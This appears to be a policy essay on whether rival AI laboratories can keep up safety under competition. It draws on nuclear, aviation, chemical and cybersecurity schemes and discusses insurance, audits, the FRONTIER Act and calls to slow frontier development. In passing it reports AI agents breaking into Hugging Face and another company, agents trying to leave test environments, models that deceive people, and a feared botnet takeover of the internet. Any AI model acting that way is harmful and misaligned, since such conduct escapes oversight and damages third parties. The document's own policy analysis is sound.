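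The risk from sharing with rivals depends on how much detail a laboratory gives. A competitor gains little from learning when an incident happened, whom it affected and which control failed. It could gain more from full logs, which may reveal how the laboratory trains and tests its agents, or from a working jailbreak that it could use to embarrass the laboratory. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, suggests that company lawyers may approve sharing sensitive research with other laboratories more readily than with the public, because it carries less risk of bad publicity. Private exchange is therefore a sensible way to send urgent technical warnings, but it does not inform customers or people harmed by a laboratory's accidents, who also need to know about them.

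## What do nuclear power, aviation and chemicals show about safety under competition?

AI laboratories began formally exchanging private warnings only in 2025, so it is too early to tell whether the warnings prevent accidents. Nuclear operators, airlines and chemical companies have run joint safety schemes for decades. Researchers have measured some of the results and have also studied whether companies in these industries became more careless when competition increased.

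### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public reaction stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which studied other dangerous industries after the 2010 spill. One company's accident hurt every operator. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979, although no law required it.

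About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of inspectors that includes experienced staff from other companies. They watch operators at work, look at maintenance and compare what they find with INPO's standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn at closed meetings how their plants compare. An executive with a bad rating has to face colleagues who could lose their own businesses if that plant has an accident. Rees named his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* after this dependence and judged INPO a surprising success.

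The operators also depend on each other financially. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every other reactor owner must contribute, with a cap of more than $100 million per reactor. The blogger Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating costs the operator money.

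The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut a plant down. Every INPO member knew that INPO could show the NRC its private assessment of a plant, though it rarely needed to. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had done so twice. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Nuclear operators report problems through two channels. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), written with INPO, explains that operators must notify the NRC of serious events immediately and send details within 60 days. The NRC publishes these reports unless they contain sensitive security information. INPO separately collects reports of minor events and equipment failures, and shares them with all its members but only to a limited extent with the NRC. If a pump bearing wears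 out early and endangers nobody, the operator can warn other owners of the same pump without prompting an inspection or press coverage.

Between 2007 and 2023, only two events at commercial reactors were serious enough to meet the NRC's criteria for a special report to Congress. The NRC also describes a long decline in significant events since its reporting rules began in 1983. But the NRC and INPO are assessing their own work, and it is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because all American operators joined, leaving no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

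Some critics thought the regulator relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

### Reactors in competitive markets

When INPO began, its members hardly competed. Most were local monopolies, and state regulators let them charge enough to cover their costs. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to cover their costs by selling power at market prices. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety.

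Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unplanned power changes fell from 2.0 to 1.2 a year at the sold reactors and from 2.0 to 1.5 at the rest. The method would attribute a fall of 0.3 to the sale, because the unsold reactors also improved by 0.5. It allows for national trends and lasting differences between plants, but assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the sales.

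Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The individual estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also produced more electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had estimated the increase at 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

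Safety and profit may have improved together because shutdowns are expensive. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stands idle. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, a ten-day shutdown costs $7.2 million. In a summary of her study, Hausman (2014) suggests that the prospect of such losses led the new owners to improve maintenance, whereas utilities that could pass their costs on to customers had less reason to.

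Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, questioned the size of the improvement. They corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods in research on unplanned emergency shutdowns, and found a much smaller effect. The effect lost statistical significance when they excluded 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. The dispute weakens the claim that competition made reactors safer, but neither side found that competition made them more dangerous.

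Hausman acknowledges that nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she has to assume that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a large one. Owners do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe because the law limits their liability. Her explanation also depends on a strict regulator that closes unsafe plants. Even under such a regulator, an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs.

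Another difference from frontier AI is that the reactor owners competed on price, and none of them could win the market by being first with something new. Restarting a reactor two months late loses two months of sales, but a rival may overtake an AI laboratory that releases a model two months late. Hausman's result is therefore good evidence that the profit motive does not always undermine safety, but it is little evidence of how firms treat safety when they are racing to release a product first.

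### A warning that never reached TWA

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

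The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so NASA receives them instead. It removes identifying details, sends out alerts about urgent hazards and puts reports in a public database.

Reporting also brings limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it learns of the violation some other way. This encourages people to admit honest mistakes that might otherwise stay hidden. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

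Airlines have pooled data on a larger scale since 2007 through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. They contribute flight-recorder data and reports from their staff to MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs the system for the FAA. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot see a particular rival's records, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone. Pooling helps reveal patterns in rare events. If each of 40 airlines gets two ground-proximity warnings a year on the same approach, each may miss the pattern, but 80 warnings in one database suggest that the approach itself needs to change.

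The FAA estimates that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. It credits a joint team of airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials, along with new aircraft and regulations. The estimate does not separate their effects, and the pooled data system was only a year old in 2008.

Flying had also become much safer before then. The oil spill commission reports that major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were making ten to twenty times as many flights. The accident rate per flight must have fallen by at least 96 per cent. Boeing had a commercial reason to improve safety, since only 20 per cent of Americans had been willing to fly in the 1950s. Better engines, radar and regulation probably also account for much of the improvement.

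Competition could still have made flying less safe by reducing airlines' profits. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, a period that includes the deregulation of fares in 1978. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, especially the smaller airlines. Poor management could cause both low profits and accidents, so this does not prove that saving money caused the accidents. Accident rates across the industry also kept falling after deregulation. The risk seems to come more from companies that are losing to their competitors than from competition itself. For AI, this would be a reason to watch a struggling laboratory more closely than a profitable leader.

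### Chemical companies without an iron fist

Chemical companies had a problem similar to the nuclear operators'. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another.

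The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on matters from pollution to emergencies. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

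King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of the most toxic 5,000 times as much as a pound of the least toxic. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A company therefore did not look bad merely for owning large plants or making products that are hard to produce cleanly.

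Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same rate. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

The evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. In a second test, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This test relied entirely on companies that joined or left during the study, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox also note that members may have recorded their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier. Non-members may also have improved because the programme drew attention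 to them.

Two kinds of free-riding could explain the poor results. Dirty companies may have joined to hide among cleaner ones, and members may have formally adopted the code without paying for the changes it required. Nash, writing about codes of this kind, adds that companies can get many of a trade association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. The programme also protected a shared reputation, so the association could meet its goal by changing public opinion without cutting emissions.

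The programme later became stricter. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an account by one of the researchers, says the industry introduced outside verification and a way to discipline companies that did not comply. Later research suggested that these changes had helped. This fits the theory that the original programme failed because it lacked checks and penalties, although other things changed in the meantime.

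The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the safety standards for offshore drilling that the government adopted as regulations, but it was also the oil industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, even though many of the same companies operated in both places. The commission recommended that the oil industry create a body like the nuclear industry's INPO. *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse's summary for the British rail industry, stresses that the commission wanted this body to supplement government regulation, not replace it.

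### Sharing cyber threats

In cybersecurity the danger comes from attackers outside the industry. Since the late 1990s, American banks, electricity companies and others have set up information sharing and analysis centres, one for each sector. When a bank finds a fraudulent email campaign, it can send other banks the addresses and files the attackers used, so that they can block these within minutes. The bank gives away little that helps a competitor win customers.

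In 2014 the antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law, but companies still worried about lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of an attack, or defences against it, with one another or the government in the ways the act allows. They must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

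The act was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods. It has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk reports that 35 business associations asked Congress to keep a clause in the annual defence bill that would renew the act through 2035. They argued that companies can share information quickly only if they are sure of their legal position. On 3 December the Senate majority leader began preparing a package that might include the defence bill (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, 2026), but the parties were still negotiating the text.

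Legal protection alone does not make companies share information. In a theoretical model published in 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed that companies which share security information can each spend less for the same protection. But each also has a reason to rely on the others and contribute too little itself. The US government's automated exchange fits this prediction. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that few participants supplied any information, which limited the exchange's value to everyone. Not all of them were free-riding, though, since a small company may have no staff to detect a new attack.

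Compulsory reporting has been slow to arrive. A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Four years later, the requirement was still not in force because the detailed rule was awaiting White House approval, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

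The schemes differ most in who checks members and what happens to careless ones. The table compares them with the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement.

| Scheme | Who checks members | What a careless member risks | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Inspectors, some from other plants | Embarrassment, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Members and, in part, the regulator |
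| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Nobody; individuals report | Normal penalties for anything outside the immunity | Everyone, after NASA removes names |
| Responsible Care before its reform | Each member checks itself | Gentle pressure | The trade association |
| Cybersecurity sharing centres | Usually nobody | Little | Members |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | No public inspection scheme | No public penalties | Members |

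Nuclear operators cooperated because one accident could ruin them all. AI laboratories share this problem only in part. One laboratory's accident can damage trust in the others, but most customers can tell ChatGPT from Claude, whereas few Americans could tell one chemical company from another. A laboratory known for caution may even gain customers and recruits when a rival has an accident. Laboratories, unlike reactor owners, also don't have to pay for one another's disasters. A catastrophe large enough to close the whole industry would affect them all, but they disagree about how likely that is. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program also shows that a shared reputation can be enough to make companies form a safety club without making the club effective.

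INPO could call on a regulator with the power to close a plant. A trade association has trouble disciplining its members alone, partly because antitrust law restricts how competitors may punish each other. No American agency licenses frontier models or routinely inspects laboratories. The ban on Fable 5 showed that the government can intervene, but laboratories could not have known in advance which kind of jailbreak would lead to a ban. Nuclear operators have detailed rules and regular inspections, so they can usually predict what the regulator will penalize. The laboratories' planned standards body would start without government oversight, which makes it more like the early Responsible Care than like INPO.

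In US aviation, people report their mistakes to NASA, which is separate from the regulator that can punish them. The UK's AI Security Institute could play the same role for AI, since it has technical staff but no power to fine anyone. It could take reports from individual engineers as well as companies, because engineers may notice near misses that managers would rather not report. Protection from punishment would need the same limits as in aviation. A report that an AI agent tried and failed to leave its test environment would be protected, but an agent's break-in at another company should lead to a public investigation.

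Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. NASA can hide a pilot's identity among many thousands, but the Forum's trial sharing scheme had six members, and a description of an unusual agent or training method might be enough to identify its developer. However, King and Lenox point out that in a small group, one or two members may care enough about the result to pay for it even if the others contribute little. A large laboratory might therefore fund shared tests or an incident database by itself.

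**Members do not compete over what they share.** A power company loses no customers by telling another how to maintain a valve, and airlines seldom advertise that they are safer than their rivals. Some AI safety information is similar, such as the accounts and methods used by a criminal group that attacks every laboratory. But a laboratory that finds a better way to train agents to resist manipulation would rather keep it to itself, because it is a selling point. Warnings about AI also go out of date faster than lessons about pumps, and a warning held until a biennial inspection may concern a model that nobody uses any more.

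## Can markets be arranged to reward safety?

American nuclear operators pay more for insurance when their plants get bad safety ratings. Several proposals would put AI laboratories under similar financial pressure while leaving them free to compete. They differ mainly in who would judge whether a laboratory is careful: an insurer, the people who buy its models and shares, or a private regulator with a government licence.

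### Liability and insurance

A laboratory that must compensate its victims has a reason to prevent accidents, but that reason is weaker if it could cause more damage than it could pay for. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. An insurer can strengthen the incentive, because it has its own money at stake and can inspect the laboratory before covering it. But insurance also creates *moral hazard*, where a company takes less care because somebody else pays for its accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

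Suppose a laboratory has a 4 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 billion of damage to other people. Better safeguards would cost $20 million a year and cut the chance to 1 per cent. Expected damage would fall from $40 million to $10 million a year, so society would gain from the safeguards. But the laboratory will buy them only if they save it more than $20 million a year. The table leaves out the insurer's running costs and profit.

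| Arrangement | Yearly cost of accidents or premiums without safeguards | With safeguards | Saving | Does the laboratory buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, laboratory can pay for everything | $40m | $10m | $30m | Yes |
| No insurance, laboratory has only $400m to lose | $16m | $4m | $12m | No |
| Full insurance, same premium either way | $40m | $40m | $0 | No |
| Full insurance, premium depends on safeguards | $40m | $10m | $30m | Yes |
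| Premium depends on safeguards, but losses capped at $500m | $20m | $5m | $15m | No |

Insurance works in this example only if the premium depends on the safeguards and the cover is large enough. A law might cap payouts by limiting what victims can claim, or an insurer might refuse to cover more than a set amount when the laboratory cannot pay the rest. With any cap below about $667 million, the safeguards would cost the laboratory more than they save it.

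The insurer also has to know how well the safeguards work. If it believed that they cut the risk only to 3 per cent, it would lower the premium by $10 million and the laboratory would not buy them. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe how owners of commercial buildings installed new roofs and made other repairs after their premiums rose. But property insurers have long records of storm damage and can inspect a roof, whereas AI insurers have few past accidents to learn from, and a model may be out of use within months of their inspecting it.

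Trout lists several things insurers can do besides set prices, including making a company pay part of each loss, monitoring it, refusing cover to careless companies and funding safety research. Critics such as the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to meet requirements superficially and hide information. Competition between insurers can therefore weaken the checks meant to discipline the laboratories.

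Trout expects insurance to add little where customers already punish a bad product. It could add most for catastrophes that hurt third parties, since these lose a laboratory few sales and its founders may be too optimistic to prepare for them. He proposes that the law require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally they would all buy this insurance from one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would ban pure captives, which a company sets up to insure only itself, because they leave the risk with that company.

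A single insurer would not need to undercut anyone. It could also pay for safety research that helps all its customers, which each laboratory underfunds because its rivals would benefit too. But this version of the market solution depends on a monopoly that rival laboratories own together. It resembles the nuclear industry's INPO more than it resembles competing car insurers. Its members would also have a say in which newcomers could get cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from demand for AI insurance, although he says the company did not fund the research.

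Some harms are too large for any insurer to cover. If a pandemic caused $10 trillion of damage and the insurer could pay only $10 billion, the premium would reflect a thousandth of the harm. Many businesses also use the same few models, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. These would bring in more capital, but the event that triggers a payment may not match the actual losses, and financial markets can also absorb only so much loss.

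Insurers might prevent some huge accidents by requiring safeguards against smaller ones. For example, keeping an agent from leaving its test environment prevents both the small and the large break-ins it could cause by getting out. This argument is weaker for dangers that may not be preceded by smaller accidents, like a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Insurance seems suited to accidents that cost millions or perhaps a few billion dollars, and governments would have to deal with larger ones directly.

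### Disclosure to buyers and investors

Buyers and investors could reward careful laboratories if they could recognise them. Tomei and colleagues propose standard disclosures on matters such as how a laboratory handles personal data, what behaviour it intends its models to have and how it tests them against attack. They argue that uncertainty makes AI less valuable to a business, and express this as

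value = E − λσ,

where E is the average profit the buyer expects, σ is how widely the profit could vary and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation.

For example, suppose a bank expects to earn $10 million from an AI system, with σ at $8 million and λ at 0.5. The system is then worth $6 million to the bank. If reliable test results halved σ, it would be worth $8 million, so a supplier who provided them could charge up to $2 million more. A less cautious buyer, with a λ of 0.1, would pay only $0.4 million more. Tomei and colleagues note that investors become less averse to risk when hype about AI is high, which is also when laboratories are probably in the greatest hurry.

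The formula also leaves out harm to other people unless the buyer has to pay for it. Investors also overlook some of this harm. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the company has had to tell shareholders about risks that matter to their investment. Public dangers matter to them mainly when they could lead to lawsuits, new laws or lost sales. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

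Most buyers cannot judge a safety report, but auditors can do it for them without revealing a laboratory's methods to its rivals. Large buyers, such as hospital groups or government departments, can then require a good audit before buying.

A widely used safety score would tempt laboratories to pursue the score rather than safety, as Chatbot Arena tempted them to pursue votes. Auditors could reduce the problem by changing their tests, keeping some secret, and choosing for themselves which version of the model to test.

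Some AI suppliers already promise to cover their customers' legal losses without limit, according to Tomei and colleagues. This gives suppliers a reason to avoid faults that could get a customer sued, but it also lets customers stop worrying about safety, since the supplier will pay.

### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes making companies hire a private regulator to check them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, first published the idea in 2019. The government would decide what outcome it wants, license private regulators that can show they achieve it, and audit their results. The regulators would compete on price and method.

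Suppose a government sets a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions for banks that use AI. One regulator might write rules and send inspectors, while another builds software that continuously samples each bank's transactions. If the second regulator catches as much fraud for less money, banks will choose it, and other regulators will have to improve. A regulator whose clients exceed the maximum could lose its licence.

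The proposal tries to solve two problems. Governments are slow to write detailed technical rules, and the industry bodies that write technical standards have no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should accept in return for better products. Hadfield and Clark would leave that choice to governments and the technical methods to the market. A regulator could work in several countries with a licence from each, so governments would not have to agree on one global rulebook. Hadfield and Clark do not think the approach would work everywhere.

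It works best if the government can measure the outcome. A bank has thousands of transactions to check, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose one regulator has five clients that each run a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a year, and a laxer regulator has five that each run a 2 per cent risk. The careful regulator has a 61 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the lax one has a 36 per cent chance. The government would therefore learn little from ten good years about which is better, and would have to judge them by near misses and its own tests instead.

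Laboratories would also be tempted to hire the most lenient regulator. Regulators could then compete by lowering their standards, unless the government audited them and withdrew the licences of those that were too lax. But this oversight would require officials with much of the expertise whose shortage led to the proposal.

Under Ball's plan, laboratories could choose private certification in return for protection from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when users misuse their models. The protection would not extend to civil-rights or consumer-protection law. Ball adds that a certifying body could pass safety information between laboratories, which might break antitrust law if they exchanged it directly.

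Laboratories will join a voluntary scheme only if they value the protection from lawsuits it offers. If they expect courts to blame the user anyway, few will join. If they do fear lawsuits, many will join, but victims of misuse will lose a source of compensation, and insurers will have less reason to charge careless laboratories more. If the $1 billion accident in the table resulted from user misuse, a certified laboratory would save nothing by buying the safeguards, so it would buy them only if its certifier insisted. Ball's plan therefore relies heavily on the quality of the certifiers, whereas Trout's relies on laboratories remaining liable.

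### From Sacramento to Congress

Two California bills from 2025 would have created parts of this system. SB 813 resembled Ball's plan. Private bodies authorised by the state would have certified developers that chose to apply, and certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Neither bill became law that year, and California enacted SB 53 instead.

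DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that, among the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires third-party audits. Virginia has told its officials to study whether independent verification would work, but its law imposes no requirements on developers.

The FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would create a three-level national system. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). "Spending" refers to AI development over the previous 36 months. Each level adds to the duties of the one above it.

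| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

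Each year, an auditor checks whether a laboratory followed the rules, including its own framework, so a laboratory that promised little could pass fairly easily. A verifier continually assesses whether the precautions are good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and if it found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model. Laboratories that broke the audit or verification rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

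Under the July bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Deciding whether they do is partly a judgement about values. Verifiers could reasonably disagree about how much medical research would have to speed up to justify a small chance of mass deaths. Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to make this kind of choice. The new Under Secretary of Commerce who would license the verifiers could narrow the question by setting more precise rules.

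Developers would have gained protection from new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but the summary lists no protection from lawsuits in return for verification. Trahan's revision of 19 November would remove most of the protection from state rules, because stricter state laws would still apply. According to Lau and colleagues, the revision would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

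The revision's prospects are uncertain. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)), and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Bills that do not pass by early January expire with the current Congress. Democrats will then control both houses, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law hard to predict (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). A new version would also compete with a bill on testing and auditing being drafted by Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

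### Who chooses the auditor?

Under the July bill, the largest laboratories would choose their own verifiers and presumably pay them. A verifier with three clients could lose a third of its income by angering one. Fathom (2026), a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, promotes independent verification. It replies that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. The bill would also have Congress's auditors report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. These checks would help, but they might come after a verifier had approved something dangerous.

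An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), suggests a stronger remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In the experiment, a random group of factories got randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

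The Under Secretary could assign verifiers in the same way and collect their fees from the laboratories. But pollution is easier to measure than the risk from a new model, and random assignment needs several competent verifiers. Congressman Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a powerful model before release.

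Even an honest verifier may miss what a laboratory does not record. Employees can supply some of the missing information, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the July bill gave employees no way to report violations.

### The burden on small companies

An audit that costs $2 million is trivial for a laboratory that spends $1 billion but could ruin one that spends $5 million. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by requiring audits only of large developers, and officials could raise the thresholds as training became cheaper. But a company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent billions on research and sold almost nothing would avoid the audit, even though it could still have an accident inside its own offices.

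Differences between state laws may burden small companies more than the audits do. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that replacing such laws with a national standard would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the group's assumptions. A single standard would still save start-ups some legal work, but a national minimum that states could exceed would save them less.

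Compulsory insurance would let a small company take on risks that otherwise only a large one could survive, but newcomers without a track record might be unable to afford the premium. Trout's proposal avoids part of this problem by applying only to major developers.

### Public charters

Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further than any of these schemes. Under the framework she released in October 2026, an AI company would need a public charter to operate, renewed every ten years. Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority, funded by charter fees, would decide on those for smaller companies, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains.

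High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, so a company could not pick a friendly examiner. Federal inspectors could also order an emergency shutdown. Each company's board would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and executives would certify every three months, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying.

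Under Jayapal's framework, companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Google, which has its own data centres and builds Gemini, would apparently have to split. The separation might help newcomers that now rent computing power from their competitors. But they would need permission to enter the market, and a start-up that reached a value of $1 billion would need the approval of Congress, where its established rivals have more lobbyists. Jayapal has not yet turned the framework into a bill, and it does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

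## Can rival laboratories agree on common rules and a slower pace?

Congress may take years to pass any of these schemes, and laboratories could meanwhile agree on rules among themselves. In the second half of 2026, their employees asked for ways to slow AI development, several chief executives said they favoured a slower pace, three laboratories planned a standards body and six companies signed an accord with the US president. The companies have so far promised to have their systems checked, but none has accepted a common limit on how fast it may improve them.

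### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essays

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

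The letter's signers noted that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could predict how much this would speed up progress. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This modest request probably helped them win support. The day after the letter was published, thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 signatures and endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

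Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went slightly further. He said on a podcast that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for some of the new abilities.

On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the time had come, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, he had concluded from the Hugging Face attack that a more capable but equally badly behaved group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

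Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models do deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can now study these problems directly. He believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, if laboratories used them for safety work.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each laboratory would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Laboratories in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.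 Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination on limiting progress were legally difficult and would need government support.

Other chief executives agreed with different parts of the plan. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

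Musk's version would not cover the risks from models inside laboratories, which worry Amodei most. Keeping a powerful model unreleased makes the public safer from misuse, but the model can still help build its successor or escape from a test. Withholding releases might even leave more computing power for research.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

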